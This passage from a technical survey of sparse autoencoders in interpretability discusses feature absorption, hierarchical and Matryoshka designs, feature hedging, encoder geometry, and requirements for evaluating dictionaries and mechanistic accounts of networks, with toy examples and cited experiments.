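With $\alpha = 0.5$ and three fruits in the text, the boundary is 0.375. With one fruit, the parent is never better, because either dictionary uses one latent and only the child's is exact. The formula therefore gives no reason to avoid reporting "dog" on a text about a single dog. It matters for texts that mention several siblings, and it assumes that each sibling adds another full copy of the parent direction.

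On synthetic data, the predicted boundary was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. This was a limited test, because it only scored the same two dictionaries that the prediction compares and recorded which scored better. Training actual SAEs is a better test, and they switched between the two dictionaries at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside specific ones.

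The evidence from a real language model is mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on Pythia-160M in which the correlation was supposed to be −0.6 or lower, but it was +0.41, largely because their measure depended on family size. They then developed another measure, which compares how closely the dictionary's directions match the parent and the children, and finalized it before testing it on new families of words. With this measure, the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, and randomly assembled families didn't reproduce them. This is decent evidence that family structure shapes the dictionary, but it doesn't test the boundary itself, because the released SAEs have no $\lambda$ and the calculation used the size of each family in place of the number of children present.

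### What training finds

Both calculations identify the best dictionary, but training may not find it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran an experiment that Lionel Levine had specified in MAIS, a research agenda on superposition. MAIS includes a proof that the best dictionary for two nested features is the absorbing one derived above, with one latent for the parent and one for the joint direction. Plascencia tested whether SAEs trained on many features recover the true features or merge them in this way.

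The synthetic data had 256 true features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 possible parent-child pairs. The share of nested pairs, the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size varied across settings. Recovery meant that every true feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A merge meant that some latent was almost exactly a combination of two true features.

Plascencia trained 200 SAEs across 10 of the 165 settings and found no recoveries and no merges. The average reconstruction error was at most 0.0056, compared with roughly 5 to 9 for an SAE that always outputs zero. Yet only 215 of 51,200 possible matches between a true feature and a latent met the 0.95 threshold. The share of latents the SAEs used was also 10 to 28 times the share of true features present. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. Doubling the training length in one setting made almost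 no difference. A faster, more common training procedure gave the same result in 3,300 further fits across all 165 settings, though a third of those dictionaries had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features.

The setup limits how far this generalises. Every fit used the same draw of true features and the original SAE design, without the later methods for enforcing sparsity or reviving unused latents. In SAEs with 256 latents, about 75 to 123 were active on an average input, more than the 64 numbers needed to describe any point in the space, so the codes were not usefully sparse. The SAEs people use on language models are much sparser. A stronger sparsity penalty might not fix this, because the match with the true features was best at 0.003 and worse at 0.01, the highest value tested. Nesting also made the child features rarer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of nesting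 from the effect of rarity.

Even so, the result is a serious reason for caution about using reconstruction as evidence, because these SAEs would meet any requirement on reconstruction error while recovering almost none of the true features. It also shows that a proof about the best possible dictionary doesn't establish what a trained one will contain. Chanin and colleagues saw the predicted absorption in training, but they used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, so none of the features overlapped.

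### Building the hierarchy into training

Several newer designs change the training so that general latents survive. They impose different rules on a parent and its child.

| Design | Rule during training | Intended report on a dog text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | None | Often "dog" alone, with the animal direction folded in |
| Matryoshka SAE | Early latents must reconstruct the input without the later ones | "Animal" and "dog", with no stated link |
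| Hierarchical SAE | A child can be active only under an active parent, and each parent has at most one active child | "Animal", with "dog" beneath it |
| Tree SAE | A child can be active only under an active parent, and parent and child must both help to rebuild the child's concept | A path from "animal" to "dog" |

**Matryoshka SAEs** are named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points $m$. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first $m$ latents:

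$$L = \sum_m \Big\lVert h - b_d - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2.$$

In the animal example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the animal latent. If "dog" has absorbed "animal", this dictionary outputs nothing on a dog text and has a squared error of 2. If the animal latent stays active, the error is 1. Absorption now adds 1 to the error on each dog text and reduces the penalty (counted once, on the full dictionary) by $0.59\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1.7.

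Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka SAE with a standard one of the same size on Gemma 2 2B, each with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token. The Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard one, and needed an average of one latent per first letter instead of three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train, but these drawbacks are small if the user needs general latents that work.

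The rule doesn't guarantee that an early latent points exactly along the general concept. In the example, a one-latent dictionary has its lowest error when its direction tilts 22.5 degrees from "animal" towards "dog", because a third of the animal texts are about dogs. Reducing the full dictionary's error pulls the direction back towards "animal", but this competes with reducing the one-latent dictionary's error. Zhang and colleagues also predict that fixing a parent latent in place makes specific latents easier to lose, because each one is then worth activating only if $\lambda < \alpha^2$. In the fruit example, this lowers the threshold from 0.375 to 0.25. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing ensures the same latents will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

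**Hierarchical SAEs** group specific latents, called children, under general ones. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) builds on earlier findings that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. In its architecture, each general latent has its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent is active and selects one child. Most of these small SAEs are idle on any given input, so they add little computation.

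On Gemma 2 2B, this design had less absorption than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level latents. It also reconstructed activations better, as expected from its extra capacity. Muchane and colleagues then translated sentences and compared the eight most active latents in each language. For English and French, an average of 8.4 out of 16 latents appeared in only one language, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. This suggests that the general latents depend a little less on the language of the text.

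Allowing only one active child per parent works for breeds, since few dogs are both corgis and greyhounds, but it works badly when a concept divides in more than one way. A corgi can also be a puppy, and if "corgi" and "puppy" were both children of a "dog" latent, only one of them could be active at a time.

**Tree SAEs** let a parent have several active children and can have more than two levels. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) first criticizes the usual test for identifying parents and children, activation coverage, which checks whether the parent is active nearly every time the child is. A latent that fires on 20% of all tokens passes this test as the parent of many unrelated latents. A latent for times such as "today" and "morning" also appeared to be the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was faintly active on those words too.

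They therefore add a reconstruction condition. Let $d^*$ be the true direction of the child's concept, and let $d_p$ and $d_c$ be the decoder directions of the parent and child. The score is

$$\min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p),$$

so it is high only if both latents help to rebuild the child's concept. Training sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is silent, and it adds up reconstruction errors level by level, much as a Matryoshka SAE does. From time to time it also moves unused children to parents whose inputs are common or poorly reconstructed.

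On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. They also contained many more pairs that met both conditions than any of the three rival designs did. That comparison favours the Tree SAE because its training enforces the conditions being scored. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some of its pairs still violate the reconstruction condition and that many of its latents never fire.

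Measuring $d^*$ is also difficult. Cao and colleagues use the weights of a linear probe trained to detect the child, but as the previous section explained, the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction in which the model writes it. In the animal example, the best probe for "dog" reads only $d$, because $a$ doesn't help to tell dogs from other animals. "Animal" would score zero as a parent of "dog" with this probe, but 0.71 with the average of the dog texts, which is $(a + d)/\sqrt{2}$ after scaling. A specification that adopts this condition should include a method for estimating the child's direction.

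### Is there one right level of detail?

All these designs leave open how specific the lowest level of the hierarchy should be. If the model had a definite list of basic concepts, a large enough dictionary might find it, and the builder wouldn't have to choose. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

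Stitching tests whether a small dictionary is complete by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the small SAE was missing something. If it gets worse, the small SAE already had that information and is now counting it twice, so the new latent should replace an old one. In GPT-2 small, cosine similarity predicted most cases, and latents that scored below 0.7 against everything in the small dictionary tended to help. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size. The smaller dictionary therefore lacked some concepts altogether, rather than just describing them more coarsely.

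To test whether the latents of large dictionaries are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. A larger dictionary therefore consists partly of combinations of what a smaller one lists separately. We would expect this from the animal example, where the joint latent $(a + d)/\sqrt{2}$ is a sum of two concepts.

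The stitching result is stronger than the meta-SAE result. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A language model matched the breakdown to the right latent 73% of the time, but the test was fairly easy because four of the five descriptions it chose from were random.

The experiments make it unlikely that any one size of standard SAE gives a complete and atomic list of concepts, because enlarging the dictionary adds missing concepts but also combines existing ones. They are weaker evidence about the model itself, because the sparsity penalty rewards combinations such as "red square" whether or not the model treats them as units. Bussmann and colleagues found fewer signs of combination in Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same kind of activations. Leask and colleagues, who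 studied two small models, are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

A requirement can also fix the level of detail before anyone trains a dictionary. For a content filter, it might require the latent named "animal" to be active on at least 99% of texts about any animal on a given list. For a tool for browsing a model's concepts, it might require a specific latent's parent to be active whenever that latent is, while allowing a concept to have more than one parent. A builder who prefers short reports can accept "dog" alone, provided the tool also supplies a table showing that "dog" implies "animal". Checking any of these requirements takes only labelled texts and the latents' activations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* measures absorption by counting the labelled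 tokens on which a specific latent is active and no general one is.

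## Representing concepts that occur together

When a model processes a picture of a red square, a dictionary could represent "red" and "square" as two latents or "red square" as one. A hierarchy that places "dog" under "animal" works because every dog is an animal, but it doesn't help here because a red object can have any shape and a square can have any colour. The builder has to decide what counts as the right description.

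### Two colours and two shapes

Suppose every input shows one object, either red or blue and either a square or a circle. The model writes the colours along $r$ and $b$ and the shapes along $s$ and $c$, four perpendicular directions of length one. Its activations on a red square are then $h = r + s$. Two dictionaries of four latents reconstruct every input exactly:

| | Separate latents | Combined latents |
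|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Red, blue, square, circle | Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
| Latents active on a red square | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation | $1 + 1 = 2$ | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

As with "animal" and "dog", the combined set has the lower loss for any positive penalty weight, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their activations.

The choice matters more as the lists grow. With ten colours and ten shapes, the separate set has 20 latents and the combined set has 100. To find everything red using the combined set, a user has to collect ten latents. If the training data contained no blue circles, the combined set would have no latent for one, while the separate set could describe it with "blue" and "circle".

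### Features of the activations and features of the model

Sparsity may favour the combined set, but the model might not use it. Imagine two models with identical activations at this layer. In the first, a later neuron computes $r \cdot h$, which is 1 for anything red. In the second, a later neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r \cdot h + s \cdot h - 1),$$

which is 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects. An SAE trained on this layer receives the same data from both models, so it has no basis for giving them different dictionaries. If the requirement is to match what the later layers read, any single dictionary is wrong for at least one of the two models.

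This is the difference between features of the activations and features of the model. Features of the activations describe the statistical structure of one layer's outputs, ideally in as few bits as possible. Features of the model are the variables used in its computations, and a good set of them makes the diagram of the whole computation as simple as possible.

The structure in a model's activations can also differ from the structure its computations use in other ways. Suppose a model's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats them as independent. The curve will show up in the activations although no computation depends on it. Or suppose ten neurons together approximate $x^2$. The next layer reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional space, and nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the others.

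In both imagined models, the step from a red square to a blue square is $b - r$, and so is the step from a red circle to a blue circle. A method that looked for such parallel steps could find the separate set in either model without examining any later layer. But only the first model uses these steps, so finding them doesn't show that a model uses them.

A model can also use both descriptions at once, with one later neuron reading "red" and another reading "red square". A sum that includes all of these latents at full strength can't reconstruct $h$, because the separate latents already add up to $h$ and the combined one adds another $h$, giving $2h$. Halving every activation would correct the reconstruction, but the activations would no longer be the values that the later neurons read.

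### Can later computation decide?

The most direct reply is to look beyond the layer. A researcher can overwrite the colour part of the activations, turning $r + s$ into $b + s$, and watch a later neuron $g$. Running all four objects gives the interaction between colour and shape, the same quantity that separated AND gates from OR gates:

$$I = g(r+s) - g(r+c) - g(b+s) + g(b+c).$$

For the first model this is $1 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 0$, and for the second it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, so four runs are enough to tell the two models apart. It is best to measure the next layer rather than the final output, because a model could read colour and shape separately and combine them several layers later. Gradients help too. In the $x^2$ example, the gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations always points along the one direction that matters.

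Interventions are better at checking a candidate direction than at finding one. A direction that is mostly "red" with a little of something else mixed in would produce nearly the same changes as the right direction. A researcher also has to know what the model should do after the change, which is easy for coloured shapes and much harder for a concept like "hypothetical".

Another reply is that the choice doesn't matter to a human reader. Everything red in this world is either a red square or a red circle, so a reader can work out the influence of "red" on the output from those two latents. Someone who knows that the model represents redness and squareness has learned most of what they wanted, whichever way the dictionary lists them.

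A feature for a combination, such as "red square", means something to a reader, while most lists of neuron activations don't. The usual objection, that accepting such features would also justify reading raw neurons because every feature is some combination of those, therefore seems too strong. But using these features does depend on the list of combinations being short and complete, so it works better for four objects than for a monitor that has to recognise a familiar colour on a shape missing from its training data.

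### When several features are active at once

Sparsity doesn't always favour combined latents, according to a common counterexample. Suppose there are nine colours and nine shapes, and three of each are active at a time. The separate set has one latent per colour and one per shape, so it has 18 latents, six of them active. The combined set has one latent per colour-shape pair, so it has 81 latents, nine of them active. The separate set is sparser because fewer of its latents are active.

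The activations are only the sum of three colours and three shapes, so they contain no record of which colour belongs to which shape. An encoder can pair the first colour with the first shape, the second with the second and the third with the third, and these three combined latents reconstruct the input exactly.

| | Active latents | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 6 | 6 |
| Combined, all nine pairs | 9 | 4.24 |
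| Combined, paired off | 3 | 4.24 |

So the counterexample holds only if the penalty counts active latents and the encoder can't pair them off. Under the original SAE's penalty on total activation, the combined set has the lower penalty even with all nine pairs active, because each pair's activation is then only 0.47.

An encoder's design determines whether it can pair features off. A standard encoder computes all its activations in one pass. If it treats the colours alike and the shapes alike, it gives all nine pairs the same score and can't keep three and drop six. An encoder that picks one latent, subtracts its contribution and then picks the next can easily pair them off.

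Pairing also relies on colours and shapes being equal in number and strength. Every combined latent adds as much colour as shape, so combined latents alone can't rebuild four colours and two shapes. A larger dictionary with 81 pairs and 18 single features could do it with four active latents (two pairs and two colours), whereas the separate set needs six. Even when the separate set is sparser, its sparsity isn't evidence of which set the model uses.

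Varied data help more than the number of active features does. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until a tree appears alone, when the speaker needs another word to cancel the sidewalk. They prove a general version for the case where each activation is a sum of at most $K$ true features, every combination of $K$ features occurs, and the strengths vary freely. Any dictionary whose directions don't overlap too much then needs at least $K$ active latents to reconstruct some activations, and if it has fewer entries than there are true features, it sometimes needs at least $2K$.

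The colour-and-shape example meets neither condition, since no object is both red and blue and the strengths never vary. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that no method can use the data to separate two features that always occur together.

They also trained SAEs of nine sizes on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072. This is good evidence that dictionaries don't simply change with size, but weaker evidence about combined latents. A match required a cosine similarity of 0.7, and an equal mix of "red" and "square" has a similarity of 0.71 with "red", so a combined latent could count as a match for "red". Stable directions could also be features of the activations that the model never uses.

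Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared language models' active latents on sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun switched off when adjectives were added. If the latents were separate, the shovel latents would have stayed on and some for "yellow" would have switched on too. By contrast, sufficiently wide SAEs trained on synthetic data had mostly kept the latents of both parts.

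Latents for combinations such as "yellow shovel" would produce this pattern, but so would a change in what the model represents. In the middle layers of the main model tested, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may have represented those properties and then stopped. Absorption probably isn't the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, lost latents in much the same way. Requiring that adjectives not switch off noun latents would also rule out any SAE with a fixed number of active latents, since each latent that turns on must replace another.

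### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Correlation between concepts, even when they only sometimes occur together, also distorts dictionaries that are too small for all the features. Correlation is also what let a harm probe score 90% by detecting alarming words. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained single-latent SAEs on data containing two perpendicular true features. The first was present in 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second accompanied it.

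| Second feature present, with the first / without it | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| 20% / 20% (independent) | The first feature only |
| 20% / 0% (only with the first) | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| 20% / 10% (positively correlated) | A mixture under a weak sparsity penalty, the first only under a strong one |
| 10% / 20% (negatively correlated) | The first, minus some of the second |

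They call this hedging. Ideally the latent would track one feature and ignore the other, but squared error makes it cheaper to reconstruct both imperfectly. Let the first feature occur alone with probability $p$ and together with the second with probability $q$, and let the second never occur alone. If the latent's direction tilts by an angle $\theta$ from the first feature towards the second, the best possible error is

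$$p \sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

A small tilt barely increases the loss when the first feature is alone and noticeably reduces it when both are present. The loss is lowest at $\tan 2\theta = 2q/p$. In the second row of the table, $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.05$, which gives a tilt of 13 degrees and 0.24 times as much of the second feature as the first, close to what the SAE learned.

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and, unlike absorption, gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. A builder who shrinks a dictionary to avoid absorption will therefore get more hedging. Matryoshka SAEs also hedge in their small inner dictionaries, as when the animal latent tilted towards "dog". Chanin and colleagues reduced this hedging by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 made hedging and absorption nearly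 cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, making each level's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger level improved several benchmark scores, though no single setting was best on all of them.

One experiment measured hedging in a real model by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unextended copy. If an old latent had mixed in part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new latent's direction. In one case, a new latent for style sheets took the largest share from an old latent for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link to style sheets.

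Across widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far higher at 4,096 and below than at larger widths, and it never reached zero. The trend is convincing, but the hedging measured at the largest width is harder to interpret because the comparison subtracts movement along random directions. Learned directions lie where the activations vary most, so even without hedging, training could move old latents more along them than along random directions.

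### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents for every feature can still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five true features in 20 dimensions, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five. When they reduced the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the SAE moved away from it, and the other four latents each took on part of the shared feature. When the correlations were negative, those latents took on a negative part of the shared feature.

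In a larger test with 50 true features, the correct average number of active latents was 11. An SAE trained with an average of 18 still had many correct latents, but in one trained with 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The SAE trained with 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the correct directions, limited to the same number of active latents, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the SAE.

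Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number of latents active at once so that most latents overlap little with a typical activation, as they should if each one tracks a single rare feature. This method gave 11 for the toy model and around 200 for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Small groups of latents in those SAEs also worked best as probes for labelled concepts when around 200 were active. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100.

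These results make a very low number of active latents hard to defend, but they don't establish one right number for a language model. At 750 active latents, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so the best setting may differ from latent to latent. The right number also depends on whether concepts that occur together get combined or separate latents. A red square contains two features if the true features are colours and shapes, but one if they are coloured shapes. In the toy model, the researchers made that choice when they planted the features.

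### The geometry each encoder assumes

Even with the right width and sparsity, an encoder can detect only certain kinds of concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) analyses this using a latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent is active. A latent can match a concept only if its receptive field fits the region where the concept occurs.

| Encoder | Shape of the region | Concepts it suits |
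|---|---|---|
| ReLU, or JumpReLU (which adds a learned threshold) | Everything on one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations | A union of pyramids with their tips at the origin | Those that differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions |

Some concepts fit neither description well. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while truth may need only one. A TopK encoder gives both the same number of latents. A ReLU encoder can use more latents for one than for the other, but it can't isolate a concept that lies between two others along the same direction. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no encoder suits every model, and that builders should choose one that fits how the concepts are arranged. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because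 builders usually hope to learn that arrangement from the SAE.

A ReLU encoder can represent a red square with separate latents for red and square, or with one latent for the combination. The condition $r \cdot h > 0.5$ picks out red objects and $r \cdot h + s \cdot h > 1.5$ picks out red squares. Both boundaries are flat, so the sparsity penalty determines which representation the encoder learns. With TopK, the builder's choice of $k$ determines this. If $k = 1$, only the combined latent can reconstruct the input, while $k = 2$ also allows the separate latents.

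One-pass encoders also work best when the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular. If a dictionary contains $r$, $s$ and $(r+s)/\sqrt{2}$, all three match a red square, and an encoder that only measures each match counts the same information twice. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with an older algorithm called matching pursuit. The encoder selects the latent that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left.

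On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this SAE reconstructed images better than four one-pass designs at every sparsity level tested. Its dictionary contained more overlapping directions than theirs, but the ones it selected for any single image overlapped less. The latents it selected first tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. MNIST is a limited test because it contains only small images of digits.

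Matching pursuit's default representation of the red square depends on the relative strengths of the colour and the shape. Suppose the colour has strength $x$ and the shape a smaller or equal strength $y$. The three latents above then score $x$, $y$ and $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$, so matching pursuit picks the combined latent first whenever $y$ is more than 0.41 times $x$. At equal strengths the tool reports "red square", but if the shape has only 0.3 times the strength of the colour, it reports "red" and then "square". A user could easily mistake this switch for a change in how the model represents the object.

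### Three ways to write the requirement

A specification can settle the choice by stating what the dictionary has to match.

| Requirement | Report on a red square | Evidence it needs | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the model's computation | Whatever the later layers read | Interventions or gradients | Predicting or editing behaviour |
| Match the data | Whichever set is sparser at a fixed error | One layer's activations | Compressing or summarising activations |
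| Report both | "Red" and "square", or alternatively "red square" | Activations, plus a table linking the two sets | Exploring a model before its use of the concepts is known |

A requirement to match the computation could read: "If changing the colour has the same effect on the next layer for every shape, the dictionary must have a latent for each colour." If the effect depends on the shape, the dictionary would need combined latents, and if the effect depends on the shape for only some neurons, it would need both kinds. The requirement should list the colours, shapes and neurons to test, because checking every pair of concepts in a large dictionary would take too many runs.

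A requirement to match the data is easier to check, but it has to specify the dictionary size, the number of active latents and the type of encoder, since each of these can change the result. It should also prohibit describing the latents as the concepts the model uses.

When the tool reports both the separate concepts and their combination, it should present them as alternatives, each of which reconstructs the activations by itself. For the red square, it should give one list with "red" and "square" at strength 1 and another with "red square" at strength 1.41. A developer who later finds out which neurons read the layer can choose between the lists without retraining the dictionary.

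## Comparing requirements across methods and checking them for conflicts

Even when each requirement on a list is sensible, the requirements can contradict one another, so that no tool meets them all, or they can allow several incompatible reports. A builder can check for both problems before writing any code, but only by considering all the requirements together. Two research groups have published lists of requirements, one for dictionaries and one for step-by-step accounts of a whole network.

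### Five criteria for a dictionary

Zhang and Wang, who objected that SAE metrics had accumulated without an objective, start from a purpose. They want latents to be the units among which an attribution divides the credit, so a person has to be able to read each latent as one concept. Four of their five criteria describe how the latents should match the concepts worth explaining:

| | At least one | At most one |
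|---|---|---|
| Latents for each concept | Completeness | Non-redundancy |
| Concepts for each latent | No dead units | Monosemanticity |

The fifth is that few latents should be active on any one input, because nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms.

The four criteria in the table can all be met only if the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are concepts. If it has fewer, some concepts have no latent or must share one, and if it has more, some latents are duplicates or never fire. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, so a builder can check the match only against a list of concepts chosen beforehand.

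Zhang and Wang use reconstruction error as a proxy for completeness, but it is a weak one because an SAE can reconstruct its data well without recovering the true features. Their measurements of monosemanticity and redundancy are more original. Most evaluations weight every latent equally, although a few latents contribute far more activation than the others. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input. Zhang and Wang therefore ranked latents by their average share of the activation, which they call dominance, and compared the top quarter with the rest in more than 600 SAEs.

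The monosemanticity test gave a language model a description of a latent and three texts to sort by how strongly they activated it. Every question included a text with high activation, so that rare latents were tested properly too. The model put all three texts in the right order 61.8% of the time for dominant latents and 64.1% for the others, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs didn't show it, but a similar gap appeared in synthetic data with known concepts. Dominant latents also had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates, defined as latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

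Some of these near-duplicates split one concept across contexts, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample but only 7 times together, and their directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the logit of the same word, "aim", by about 0.6. An attribution would credit whichever of the two fired, without showing the user that they do much the same thing.

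### Four axioms for a step-by-step account

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets requirements for a more ambitious report, a readable program that computes what the network computes in the same order. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a way of analysing software by running a simplified version of it.

Split the network into steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and the program into matching steps $h_1, \dots, h_n$. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after step $i$ into the program's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. Each axiom limits an error rate over typical inputs to $\varepsilon$:

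- **Prefix equivalence.** Run both from the start to step $i$. The translated activations must equal the program's symbols.
- **Component equivalence.** Give step $i$ of the program the network's own translated activations from the step before. Its result must match the network's.
- **Prefix replaceability.** Replace the network's first $i$ steps with the program's, translate back, and let the network finish. The output must not change.
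- **Component replaceability.** Do the same for step $i$ alone.

In symbols, the first axiom is

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_i \circ \dots \circ t_1(x)) = h_i \circ \dots \circ h_1(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Checking the steps one at a time isn't enough because errors can add up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer trained to solve 2-SAT problems. Solving one means deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition in a list, such as "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$". The model was right on 99.76% of test problems with ten conditions and up to five variables. According to their interpretation, the first layer turns the text into a list of conditions, 34 neurons in the second layer test the 32 possible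 assignments, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of those neurons fires.

The simple description of the neurons lists some assignments for each neuron and predicts that it fires if any of its assignments satisfies the problem. The other description uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a neuron less active.

| Error rate at the neuron step | Decision trees | Simple lists |
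|---|---|---|
| Program gets the neurons' states wrong | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Replacing the steps up to the neurons changes the output | 1.3% | 0.3% |

A builder who tested only the output would choose the simple lists, even though they describe the neurons much less accurately. One firing neuron is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable", so mistakes about the other neurons often don't change the output. This is a good reason to require both equivalence and replaceability.

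The results also depend on the translations, which the analyst chooses. The first step had no errors on the test problems if "$x_0$ or $x_1$" counts as the same condition as "$x_1$ or $x_0$", and an error rate of about 85% if it doesn't. At the neuron step, the translation back into activations gave firing neurons an extra-large value. Without this boost, replacement changed 24.9% of outputs for the decision trees instead of 1.3%. In an account of another model, which adds numbers modulo 113, one step matched perfectly when states with the same later effects counted as equal, but never matched when the analysts rounded to one decimal place. A specification that adopts these axioms should therefore fix the translations before measuring error rates.

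Palumbo and colleagues also propose two stricter axioms that they didn't test. One requires that compiling the program back into a network produce the same architecture, and the other requires that it produce the same weights.

### Explanatory virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to list properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data not used to build the explanation), and unification (accounting for many observations with the same parts). A good explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves its balance of accuracy and complexity.

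"Evaluating Explanations: An Explanatory Virtues Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability" rates circuits well on falsifiability but poorly on unification, because researchers rarely explain related tasks with shared components. It favors compact proofs, which convert an explanation into a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. A better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof, but nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for large models this way.

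Most of these virtues are too general to serve as requirements, and the ratings are two people's judgement. The most useful virtue for a builder is being hard to vary. For example, if a latent improves an SAE's reconstruction but has no effect on the model's later layers, its activation could be almost anything without making the explanation of the model's behaviour worse.

### Five shared demands

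Attributions, probes, dictionaries and circuits face much the same five demands, although each field has its own way of stating them.

| Demand | Attributions | Probes | Dictionaries | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | Scores predict the effect of a stated change | Swapping the concept changes the output as predicted | Later layers respond to the latents as described | The circuit alone gives the model's answer |
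| Coverage | Scores add up to the change from the baseline | The concepts together preserve the model's accuracy | Every concept has a latent | The circuit contains every contributor, backups included |
| No duplicates | One score for inputs that always agree | Separate tests for concepts that usually agree | At most one latent for each concept | Every component matters in some situation |
| Stability | Similar scores after retraining, if the question needs it | Similar accuracy on new kinds of text | The same latents in another training run | The same circuit under other reasonable settings |
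| Simplicity | Few inputs with large scores | A linear or very small classifier | Few active latents on each input | Few connections |

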